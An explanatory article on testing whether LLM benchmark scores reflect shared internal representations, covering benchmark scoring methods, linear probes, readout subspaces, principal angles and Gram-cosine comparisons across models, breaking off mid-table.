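# Whether benchmark scores reflect shared internal representations in large language models, and how to test it with probes

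## Benchmark scores, hidden states and linear probes

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Its questions come from practice material for exams such as the GRE and the US medical licensing exam. Other benchmarks are narrower, such as ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions.

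A benchmark score counts right answers but doesn't measure how the model reached them. People often read a table of scores as measuring a few underlying abilities, as if good results in medicine and law came from the same source within the model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, call this an implicit assumption that nobody had verified in the models' internal representations. Researchers can test it with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input.

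### One question inside a model

Suppose the model receives this prompt:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights Meta has published, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, processes each token's vector separately. Most current language models use this design, called the transformer.

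A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + perceptron output

A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running hidden state that each layer reads from and adds to. This view of the transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because the layers add to the stream, what layer 10 writes can still be present at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it.

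Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states for "Venus" contain nothing about options C and D. The last token of the prompt, here the colon, comes after the whole question, and the model computes its next token from the final hidden state at that position. It normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get a score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If B has a higher probability than A, C and D, the marker counts the answer as correct.

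The model has to pick Mercury and then produce the letter next to it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that these two steps happen at different places in the prompt. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and reassigned the letters while keeping the option texts in their original order. At the line break after the last option, a probe could still recover the selected option's position from the middle layers, but it could not recover the new letter. The probe could recover the letter only close to the point where the model answers.

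In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied the hidden state at the last token instead. They ran the same question twice with the correct option under different letters, and copied the hidden state from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the copy changed the chosen letter only at about layer 24 or later. Researchers who read hidden states therefore have to report which token and layer they used, because a different choice can give a different result.

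### Three ways to take a score

Comparing the probabilities of the option letters, as described above, takes little compute and needs no generated text. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that studies differ in how they tokenise the space before the letter. The method also assumes that the model's first token is its answer, and *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. A model may begin with "I believe", in which case the method compares the probabilities of letters the model was not about to output. It may also begin with "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is a valid option letter but not the model's answer.

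A second method lets the model write a short answer, then extracts the choice from the text, usually with a pattern search and sometimes with the help of another language model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs five search patterns in order, then has GPT-4o mini read the response, and uses GPT-4o mini's result whenever it gives one. Patterns work better on some models than others. *ABCD* (2026) reports that a rule looking for "answer is" worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models, but on only about 70 to 80% for two DeepSeek models.

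Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared letter probabilities with written answers on MMLU. The prompt told the models to give only a single letter. The models are old by now, but the comparison is unusually direct because it counts disagreements question by question:

| Model | Questions where the two methods disagree | Accuracy from written answer | Accuracy from letter probabilities |
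|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |

In the Mistral row, the two scores are 0.4 points apart, yet the methods disagree on one question in ten. Nearly equal scores can come from partly different sets of correct answers. Refusals add to the differences, because Llama 2 7B declined every "moral scenarios" question when it could write freely, although its letter probabilities still ranked the options. The gap between the two scores can be larger than in this table. For Gemma 7B Instruct, *Look at the Text* (2024) gives 30.2 by first token and 50.8 by written answer.

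The third method applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The extraction rule has to find the final choice in a long text that may name several options. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five extraction rules to the MMLU outputs of five such models. A strict rule ranked Qwen3-8B above the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, while a looser version of the same rule ranked Qwen3-14B first. Even with the best rule for each model, Qwen3-14B (83.8) still scored higher than Qwen3-32B (82.1).

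They then gave each model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and used the resulting answer. Qwen3-32B rose to 87.1 and Qwen3-14B to 85.0, which reversed their order even though the models' knowledge had not changed.

Generation accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly through its own output, depends on the rule used to extract answers from that output, so anyone who reports that a probe does better than the model has to say which rule produced the model's figure. Written reasoning also complicates the comparison. When a marker compares letter probabilities, the model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. But when the model first writes several thousand tokens of reasoning, the answer may form long after that point, and a probe at the end of the prompt reads an earlier stage of the work.

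### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image-recognition networks and compared the probe to a thermometer, which measures without influencing what it measures. For a four-option question the probe is:

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is a hidden state, *W* is a table with four rows, one for each option, and *b* is a list of four constants. To score option B, the probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in the second row of *W*, adds up the products and adds B's constant. Softmax turns the four scores into the probabilities *p*, and the option with the highest probability is the probe's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 16,388 adjustable numbers, compared with about eight billion in the model itself.

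The model is frozen, so its weights do not change while the probe learns. A researcher runs the model on all the questions, saves the hidden state at the chosen token and layer, and then works only with the saved vectors. Training adjusts *W* and *b* until the probe gives high probability to the right labels. This optimization problem has no local optima worse than the best solution, so two researchers with the same vectors and settings should reach nearly the same fit.

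A probe can be trained to predict either the option the benchmark marks as correct (an answer-key probe) or the option the model itself chooses (a prediction probe). The two sets of labels differ only on questions the model gets wrong, so they are hard to tell apart on an easy benchmark. Wong and colleagues describe the target of their probes in both ways, which may matter little for ARC-Easy but would matter a great deal for a hard benchmark, where the model makes more mistakes.

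A probe also needs questions that it has not seen in training. Wong and colleagues had 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, trained on 90% of them and tested on the remaining 10%. That leaves about 2,130 training questions, while a hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers. With more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels at all, including random ones, so its accuracy on the training questions is worth nothing as evidence. Only the test accuracy counts, and for four options the level to beat is roughly 25%. They took two further precautions:

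- they kept all the options of one question on the same side of the split when the probe judged options separately, since those options share most of their text;
- they penalised large weights, and chose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which repeats the split within the training data.

A linear probe's high test accuracy shows that a single linear step can recover the answer from the hidden state. It reflects how the model arranges information, rather than how much information there is. A later layer cannot contain more information about an image than the image itself. Yet when Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, because the network had made the existing information easier to separate.

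Low probe accuracy is harder to interpret. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear probes succeed on transformers because the output layer is linear, so any information it uses must lie along directions that a linear map can pick up. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20% in runs where the model had found an irregular solution. The hidden states contained the information, but in a form the probe could not use. Ordinary language models do have a linear output layer, but their intermediate layers may also hold information in other forms. A survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, finds much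 stronger support for the claim that some features are linear than for the claim that all are.

### Three senses of "shared"

The assumption under test is that scores on different benchmarks draw on common internal structure. With probes available, it separates into claims that need different experiments:

- Shared between models: on one benchmark, the directions that separate correct answers from wrong ones in one model match the directions in another model.
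- Shared between benchmarks: within one model, the directions for one benchmark match the directions for another.
- Shared with the answering pathway: the directions that the probe reads are the ones from which the model produces its own answer.

Each can hold without the others. Imagine two models, X and Y, and two benchmarks, one in medicine and one in law. Suppose that a hidden state has a few numbered directions, that it can carry the correct answer along several of them at once, and that the numbering means the same in both models. (In real models it does not, and comparing them takes extra work.)

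| The only sense that holds | Probe directions in X | Probe directions in Y | Direction behind the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | medicine 1, law 2 | medicine 1, law 2 | 3 in both models |
| Between benchmarks | medicine 1, law 1 | medicine 2, law 2 | 3 in both models |
| With the answering pathway | medicine 1, law 2 | medicine 3, law 4 | the same as the probe's, each time |

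In the first two rows, the probe may score very well while reading a copy of the answer that the model never uses. Wong and colleagues found something like this. They could read the winning option from the hidden state at the line break after the last option. But when they replaced the part of that hidden state that their four-way probe reads with the corresponding part from another run, the model's answer hardly changed. The same replacement at the final token before the answer had a strong effect.

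Kim and Lee claim that, on a given benchmark, correct answers separate from incorrect ones along closely aligned directions, even in models with unrelated architectures, while the directions for different benchmarks are nearly at right angles. They also claim that a probe's accuracy consistently matches or exceeds the model's generation accuracy. If they are right about the directions, different models have much in common on the same benchmark, even though the benchmarks have little in common with each other. Readers of score tables tend to assume nearly the opposite. Aligned probes cannot show whether the models use those directions to answer.

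All of these tests require access to a model's hidden states. Models offered only through an online service typically return text, sometimes with a few token probabilities, which is enough to score them on a benchmark but not to train a probe. Developers can examine their own closed models, as in a 2023 study of attention heads in Chinchilla-70B that Wiegreffe and colleagues mention. Otherwise, the published evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and often from small ones. Wong and colleagues, who studied two models with three and eight billion parameters, caution that where a signal appears can vary with a model's architecture, size and later training.

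## How a benchmark's readout subspace is extracted

Kim and Lee define a readout subspace as the low-dimensional subspace of a frozen model's hidden states in which a linear classifier separates a benchmark's correct answers from the wrong ones. A subspace contains a few directions and all their combinations. Researchers extract it from the weights of an answer-key probe. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) describes the steps in enough detail to repeat them.

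### Choosing the token and the layer

Park and colleagues end each prompt with an answer prefix such as "The correct answer is (", so the model's next token should be an option symbol. They save the hidden state at the prefix's last token.

Moving the reading point by even a few tokens can change the hidden state a lot. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models represent the language of a text, includes GLM, whose prompt template ends with a short marker that opens the model's reasoning. The hidden states just before and just after this marker had an average cosine similarity of 0.645, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction.

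Park and colleagues train probes at every layer, then choose which layers to use. They keep the layers where a prediction probe recovers the model's own choice with more than 85% validation accuracy. Among these, they select the consecutive layers where the answer-key probe does best. This rule favours later layers because the model's choice becomes readable late in the network. A researcher who looked only at answer-key accuracy might choose an earlier layer and get a different subspace.

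Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured how much the layer matters when probes are trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). With the hidden states reduced to five dimensions, AUC in one model ranged from 0.52 at layer 0 to 0.92 at layer 23. At layer 23, going from one dimension to five raised AUC only from 0.86 to 0.92.

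### Collecting and reducing the hidden states

Park and colleagues present each question several times with its options in different orders, so that every position is correct equally often. Otherwise the probe could gain accuracy by predicting whichever letter is correct most often. This reordering increases the number of examples without adding new questions. Their three-option version of ARC-Challenge has 6,714 training examples, which come from 1,119 questions if they used all six possible orders. All versions of a question also have to be in the same set, either training or test.

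Some researchers then reduce the number of dimensions in the hidden states before fitting a probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the states vary most and ignores the labels. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps 200 such directions, which hold over 96% of the variance. The discarded variance may still matter, since the states can vary little along a direction yet differ along it between right and wrong answers. Partial least squares (PLS), which Cho and colleagues use, finds directions along which the states vary together with the labels. Because PLS uses the labels, they fit it on the training questions only.

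A probe trained on reduced states has weight vectors with fewer entries than the original states, so the researcher has to convert them back to full size. If *P* is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 200 columns, one column for each direction kept, and *w* is a weight vector of 200 numbers, the full-size vector is *Pw*. Without this step, comparing two benchmarks in the same model would be meaningless, since each would have its own 200 coordinates.

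### Why four options give at most three dimensions

A four-option probe scores option *i* by taking the dot product of that option's weight vector *w*ᵢ and the hidden state *h*. Cho and colleagues train their probes with an L2 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Park and colleagues train for up to 1,000 passes through the data and keep the version with the best validation accuracy.

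The fitted weights contain a part that has no effect on the answer. Add the same vector *v* to all four weight vectors, and the score of option *i* becomes

(*w*ᵢ + *v*) · *h* = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *v* · *h*

The extra term *v* · *h* is the same for every option. If the scores for A to D are 1, 3, 0 and −1 and the extra term is 5, the new scores are 6, 8, 5 and 4. B still has the highest score, and its softmax probability is still 0.83 because the factor e⁵ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

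Park and colleagues remove this part by subtracting the average of the four weight vectors from each of them. The centred vectors add up to zero, so the one for D is minus the sum of the other three. Four options therefore give at most three independent directions out of 4,096, and *k* options give at most *k* − 1.

Centring matters most when the fit has no penalty. An L2 penalty pushes the average of the four weight vectors to zero, because a nonzero average increases the penalty without improving any answer. Without a penalty, plain gradient descent leaves the average at its random initial value, because the updates to the four vectors sum to zero. If two probes of the same width started from the same random numbers, their uncentred weights would share a direction unrelated to the benchmark.

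The last step turns the centred vectors into an orthonormal basis, a set of directions of length 1 at right angles to each other:

```
W  = probe weights                    # 4 x 4096
Wc = W - average of the four rows     # rows add up to zero
U, S, V = svd(transpose(Wc))          # singular value decomposition
Q  = columns of U where S > tolerance # 4096 x 3 at most
```

The singular values in `S` show how strongly the probe relies on each direction, but the basis `Q` does not include them. Park and colleagues set the tolerance just above rounding error, which in 32-bit arithmetic would be about 0.05% of the largest singular value. A direction with 1% of the largest singular value therefore counts as much as the strongest direction in later comparisons. The individual columns of `Q` also have no meaning, because rotating them within the subspace gives an equally good basis.

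### Letter probes and correctness probes

In the question about the planet closest to the Sun, option B is Mercury. A letter probe receives the hidden state at the end of the whole prompt, and its correct output is B. If the researcher moves Mercury to position C, the correct output becomes C.

A correctness probe works on one question-and-answer pair at a time. It should output true when given the hidden state after "Which planet is closest to the Sun? Mercury" and false if the answer is changed to "Venus". To answer a four-option question, the researcher scores all four pairs with the probe and picks the answer with the highest score. Cho and colleagues train such probes on pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

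| | Letter probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the reading point | question and all options | question and one answer |
| Label | A, B, C or D | true or false |
| Dimensions after centring | up to 3 | 1 |
| Label changes when the options are reordered | yes | no |

A letter probe can only work if the hidden state already connects the answer to its letter or position. Some of the probe's directions may therefore be letter directions, which raise the probability of "B" as the next token whatever the question. Park and colleagues compared their prediction probe's subspace with the rows of the output matrix for the option symbols. At the layers they used, the average angle was about 65 to 70 degrees, compared with 88.7 degrees for random subspaces, so the two overlapped somewhat but were far from matching. An answer-key probe may overlap with those rows to a similar degree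 when the model is usually right, because its labels are then nearly the same as the prediction probe's.

Correctness probes avoid the answer letters, but they can still depend on the wording of the verdict if the prompt asks the model for one. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tests a correct-or-incorrect readout under different answer words. The readout's AUC was 0.690 when "No" meant correct and 0.675 when "False" did. Removing a subspace for the verdict's wording raised these to 0.772 and 0.783.

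The choice of probe affects what a comparison between benchmarks can show. Two letter probes may look alike because both benchmarks label their answer options A to D, or different because one benchmark uses 1 to 4 instead. Two correctness probes may look alike because both pick up a general signal that a statement is true.

### The same accuracy from different subspaces

Several directions can separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. For example, a correctness probe might have only two features, each averaging +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.9, so when one misclassifies an answer, the other usually does too.

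| Weights | Angle from the first feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 84.1% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 45° | 84.8% |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 84.1% |

The top and bottom rows are at right angles but equally accurate. With 200 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 84% is about 2.6 points, which is too large to distinguish any of the three by accuracy.

Sampling error alone can rotate the fitted direction. Suppose the researcher has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers and knows the noise exactly, so the only error is in the estimated averages. If the estimated difference between the two features were off by two standard errors, the best-fitting direction would move from 45° to about 14° or 76°, but its true accuracy would still be 84.5%. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so sampling error can rotate the direction in far more ways than it can with two features.

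A strong L2 penalty makes the direction vary less from sample to sample. As the penalty grows, the weight vector turns towards the line between the average correct state and the average incorrect state, which stays close to 45° in this example. Cho and colleagues found that this line alone, with no trained classifier, reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 across nine models. But the penalty's effect depends on the scale of each feature. Doubling the second feature's scale would move the strongly penalised direction to 63° in the new coordinates, so standardising the hidden states before fitting can change the subspace.

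The choice of layer also affects the direction a probe finds. In Cho and colleagues' models, probe weights from different layers in the last 30% of the network had an average similarity of 0.81, so these layers tend to give related but not identical directions.

Real hidden states can hold a lot of duplicate information. In *Beyond Accuracy*, probes for a text's language were still at least 0.997 accurate when retrained after a subspace was removed. Language is easy to detect, so information about correctness is probably less redundant. Still, when Cho and colleagues repeatedly fitted a correctness probe and removed its direction, performance fell gradually. Removing the first direction caused the largest drop, but the remaining directions still held some information that later probes could use.

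*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* uses the same fit-and-remove procedure to compare a model's stated confidence with a measure of how likely the model is to be right. Single directions for the two were nearly orthogonal. Because another direction might have worked equally well, the study also extracts ten directions for each. The two sets were still nearly orthogonal, which is better evidence of separation than one pair of weight vectors could give.

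### Testing stability by resampling

A researcher can measure how far the subspace moves by extracting it more than once from the same model and benchmark:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves, keeping all option orders and answers for a question together.
2. Train a probe on each half with the same token, layer and penalty, then centre the weights and take a basis.
3. Measure the angles between the two subspaces.
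4. Repeat with many random splits and report the spread.

The angle between subspaces extracted from two halves of the same benchmark is a reference point for every other comparison. An angle of 80 degrees between MMLU and another benchmark is strong evidence of a difference if two halves of MMLU give subspaces 20 degrees apart, but very weak evidence if the halves are 75 degrees apart. The angle between random subspaces marks the other end of the scale. Park and colleagues averaged 100 random draws and got about 88.7 degrees.

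Halving the data makes each probe noisier, so the test somewhat understates how stable the full-data subspace is. A bootstrap keeps the original sample size by drawing questions with replacement, but two bootstrap samples share many questions, which makes their subspaces look more alike. Repeating the extraction with a different penalty, neighbouring layers and other option symbols is also useful, because resampling the questions does not show how these choices affect the subspace.

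A small spread in accuracy cannot replace this test. In the two-feature example, the direction turned by 31 degrees while accuracy hardly changed. Cho and colleagues report little variation in AUC between data splits for most models, but this does not show that the directions are stable.

### How many dimensions correctness needs

A letter probe is limited to three directions because there are four options, so this limit doesn't show how many directions the model uses to represent correctness. To study that, Cho and colleagues used PLS to reduce hidden states to between 1 and 32 dimensions, then trained a correctness probe on the reduced states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe did best with two to eight dimensions for all eleven models. The probe's score for GPT-2 fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32, while its score for Qwen2.5-14B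 hardly changed.

They then tested an eight-dimensional projection on four question sets, fitting it separately on each: TruthfulQA, SciQ (science), FEVER (fact-checking) and CommonsenseQA. AUC was between 0.79 and 0.96 for five instruction-tuned models, and between 0.61 and 0.84 for three GPT-2 models. Eight was a fixed choice, and a sweep on Qwen2-7B shows that the best number varies:

| Question set | 1 dimension | 8 dimensions | 32 dimensions | Best result |
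|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.929 with 12 |
| SciQ | 0.963 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.967 with 3 |
| FEVER | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.948 | 0.963 with 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.902 | 0.871 | 0.851 | 0.914 with 2 |

On three of the four sets, a single dimension comes within 0.015 of the best result. The best number of dimensions for TruthfulQA is also uncertain, since the main sweep gave 5 for the same model. Cho and colleagues note that the difference between 8 and 12 here is within the noise.

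These numbers describe how many dimensions the probe can use before it starts to fit noise. A linear true-or-false probe trained on eight dimensions still has only one weight vector, so it gives only one direction when mapped back to the original space. With more labelled answers, the probe could probably use more dimensions.

Cho and colleagues also used interventions to count dimensions. Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for a subspace of a chosen size whose contents, when swapped between a correct and an incorrect example, flip the predicted label. The best size was between one and five dimensions on the five models they tested. Erasing the correctness signal reduced detection to chance, but this does not show how many dimensions the signal occupies, because removing one well-chosen direction is in theory enough to hide a true-or-false label from every linear probe.

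A few dimensions seem to be enough to detect correctness on a given question set. The evidence does not establish exactly how many are needed, and Cho and colleagues leave open what the individual dimensions represent.

### Readout subspaces of the output matrix

Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* uses "readout subspace" differently, for the subspace containing the directions that the model's unembedding (output) matrix amplifies most. Extracting it requires no benchmark or answer key, and it is the same whichever questions the model receives.

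In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) define a "predictive readout subspace" for each layer. They train a correction that lets the model's output layer predict the next token from an intermediate hidden state, and keep the directions that the correction changes most. They vary the number of directions kept from 1% to 50% of the model's width, or about 41 to 2,048 directions in a model with a width of 4,096. A direction already aligned with the output layer needs little correction, so this method could miss it even if it is important for the prediction.

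| Used by | Source of the directions | Needs an answer key | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | probe trained on one benchmark | yes | a few |
| Xu | unembedding matrix | no | set by the researcher |
| Lombardo and colleagues | learned correction at each layer | no | 1% to 50% of the width |

The strongest directions of the output matrix are also a poor guide to which answer the model chooses. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) studied the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least. In all ten models, changing the final hidden state along these directions moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but altered the prediction several times as much. This is again because a shift common to all scores has no effect on the prediction. If "cup" and "glass" are both likely next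 words, the choice between them depends only on the difference in their scores, and that difference can lie along a direction where the rest of the vocabulary hardly varies. The same could be true of the letters A to D, so keeping only the strongest output directions might remove the ones that separate the options.

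## How two readout subspaces are compared

Kim and Lee's findings depend on a measure of how similar two readout subspaces are. Within one model, a researcher can calculate it from the directions alone. Directions from two different models are not comparable, so the researcher has to run the same questions through both models.

### Two subspaces in one model

Suppose a researcher trains one letter probe on MMLU and another on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, at the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe gives a three-dimensional subspace, and principal angles measure how far apart the two subspaces are. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and the third is the smallest between directions perpendicular to the first two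 pairs.

There is a direct way to calculate them, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) sets out. If the columns of *U* and *V* are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of *U*ᵀ*V* are the cosines of the principal angles. *U*ᵀ*V* is a small table of dot products between the columns of *U* and the columns of *V*. For example, with two dimensions each:

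```
U: axis 1 and axis 2
V: axis 1 and a direction 60° from axis 2, tilted towards axis 3

UᵀV = | 1   0   |
      | 0   0.5 |
```

The cosines are 1 and 0.5, so the angles are 0° and 60°. Dividing the sum of the squared entries of *U*ᵀ*V* (its squared Frobenius norm) by the number of dimensions *k* gives a single number, the normalised overlap. It equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which here is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones, whichever bases the researcher chose.

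*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) and *DecodeShare* (2026) both use this measure. *DecodeShare* finds that a subspace estimated from a few tasks overlaps strongly with one estimated from all of them. Lombardo and colleagues average the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.75 in the example, so their values are not comparable with those in the other two papers.

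Two random subspaces have an expected overlap of *k*/*d*, where *d* is the width of the hidden state. We can rotate the axes so that the first *k* span the first subspace. The squares of a random unit vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*. The *k* coordinates inside the first subspace therefore contribute *k*/*d* on average. Each of the *k* columns of *V* contributes this amount, and the overlap is their total divided by *k*, so it also averages *k*/*d*. With three dimensions and a width of 4,096, the baseline is 3/4,096, or about 0.0007. The angles then average between 88 and 89 degrees, in line with what Park and colleagues measured for random subspaces.

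Almost any real relationship will exceed this baseline. An overlap of 0.01 is 14 times chance, yet it corresponds to angles of about 84 degrees. The baseline also assumes that probe weights could point anywhere, although hidden states vary mostly along a few directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in hidden states of 8,192 numbers. If the weights of two probes lay entirely within the same 100 directions, the chance overlap would be 3/100, about 40 times higher. Probes trained on shuffled labels would give a fairer baseline because they use the same hidden states as the real probes.

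Principal angles depend only on the probe weights, so the two benchmarks don't need to share any questions. For this reason, *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein et al., 2023) uses them to compare nine language tasks, including sentiment and question answering, within BERT, an older language model.

### Why the angles fail between models

A basis from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and one from Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192, so *U*ᵀ*V* is undefined. Equal widths do not solve the problem, because the 17th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 17th number in another's. Training starts from random weights, and different starts can arrange the same information differently. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared models trained on the same data from different random starts, the angles were consistently above 80 degrees. Models with the same random start but slightly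 different training data were only about 60 degrees apart.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove how much freedom remains even when two models behave identically. Let model X have final hidden states *h* and an unembedding matrix Λ. Model Y has final hidden states *Ah*, where *A* is an invertible matrix, and its unembedding matrix is Λ*A*⁻¹. Its logits are

(Λ*A*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = Λ*h*

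which are the same as X's for every prompt. Their theorem covers the reverse direction. If two models of equal width always produce the same logits, then under some technical conditions their final hidden states must be related by such a matrix, plus a constant shift if the output layer adds constants. If *A* is a quarter turn, a probe direction along axis 1 in X lies along axis 2 in Y. The overlap is then zero, even though the models give identical answers.

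Real models show the same problem. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have hidden states of the same width, so a probe trained on one can be applied directly to the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transferred this way had a mean AUC of 0.639 on safety datasets. The AUC ranged from 0.477 to 0.790, depending on the dataset and which model the probe was trained on. The mean rose to 0.843 when the probes used coordinates based on 300 anchor examples instead of the raw hidden-state values.

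### Comparing two models on the same questions

A common set of examples also makes it possible to compare readout subspaces:

1. Run the same *n* questions through both models and save the hidden states at each probe's token and layer.
2. In each model, subtract the average hidden state and project the results onto the readout subspace. This gives a table *P* with *n* rows and *k* columns.
3. Calculate the Gram matrix *PP*ᵀ, an *n* × *n* table of dot products between every pair of questions.
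4. Treat each Gram matrix as one long vector and take the cosine between the two vectors.

The result is the Gram cosine. Both Gram matrices are *n* × *n*, whatever the widths of the models. Rotation has no effect on them. If *H* contains the centred hidden states, one per row, and *R* is a rotation, so that *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix, then:

```
rotating the model's coordinates:  (HR)(RᵀU) = HU = P
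rotating the basis U:              (PR)(PR)ᵀ = P R Rᵀ Pᵀ = PPᵀ
```

Here are the projected states of four questions in three models, with a two-dimensional readout subspace in each:

| Question | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −2) |

For Model X, the Gram matrix is:

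```
 4   0  −4   0
 0   1   0  −1
−4   0   4   0
 0  −1   0   1
```

Model Y's coordinates are Model X's rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation changes every question's coordinates but leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so their Gram matrices have a cosine of 1. Model Z's coordinates are Model X's with the first axis halved and the second doubled. The products of matching entries in the Gram matrices of X and Z add up to 32, and each matrix has a squared length of 68, so their cosine is 32/68 = 0.47.

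Model Z matters because Lee and Kondor's theorem allows stretching as well as rotation. Two models with identical outputs could therefore have a Gram cosine well below 1. A researcher can avoid this by first whitening the projected states, which means rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. The cosine between X and Z then becomes 1, but a weak, noisy direction counts as much as a strong one.

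Subtracting the average in step 2 is also essential. If a fourth model is a copy of X with questions 2 and 3 swapped, its Gram cosine with X is 25/68 = 0.37. If we then add 10 to the first coordinate of every question in both models and skip the centring, the cosine rises to 0.98, because the shared offset outweighs the differences between questions.

With centring, the Gram cosine equals linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) on the projected states. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 ways to compare neural representations, credits CKA to Kornblith and colleagues (2019). Researchers usually apply CKA to whole hidden states, where it can be high for reasons unrelated to any answer key. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) used a variant of CKA on 5,000 film-review sentences in six language models from five developers. After reduction to 200 dimensions, the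 median similarity was 0.907 and no pair was below 0.83. A high Gram cosine between two readout subspaces may therefore partly reflect how similarly the models represent text in general.

The Gram cosine requires matched examples, so each row must correspond to the same question on both sides. In the four-question example, a single swap reduced the cosine from 1 to 0.37. If the rows are unrelated, the expected cosine is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of questions. This follows from the same argument that gave *k*/*d*, because each column of *P* sums to zero after centring and therefore lies in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. The formula is exact for whitened states. For three dimensions and 3,000 questions, the baseline is about 0.001.

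To compare two benchmarks, a researcher can run one set of questions through the model and project the resulting activations onto both subspaces. The result may depend on which questions are in the set.

### What Kim and Lee's metric could be

The abstract of Kim and Lee's paper describes their metric as a "coordinate-invariant Gram cosine" with a random baseline of about 10⁻³. It does not specify which Gram matrix they use or how they treat two benchmarks with different questions. The construction above is the standard one and may differ from theirs. There are at least three candidates:

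| Gram matrix | Size | Works for models of different widths | Works for benchmarks with different questions | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
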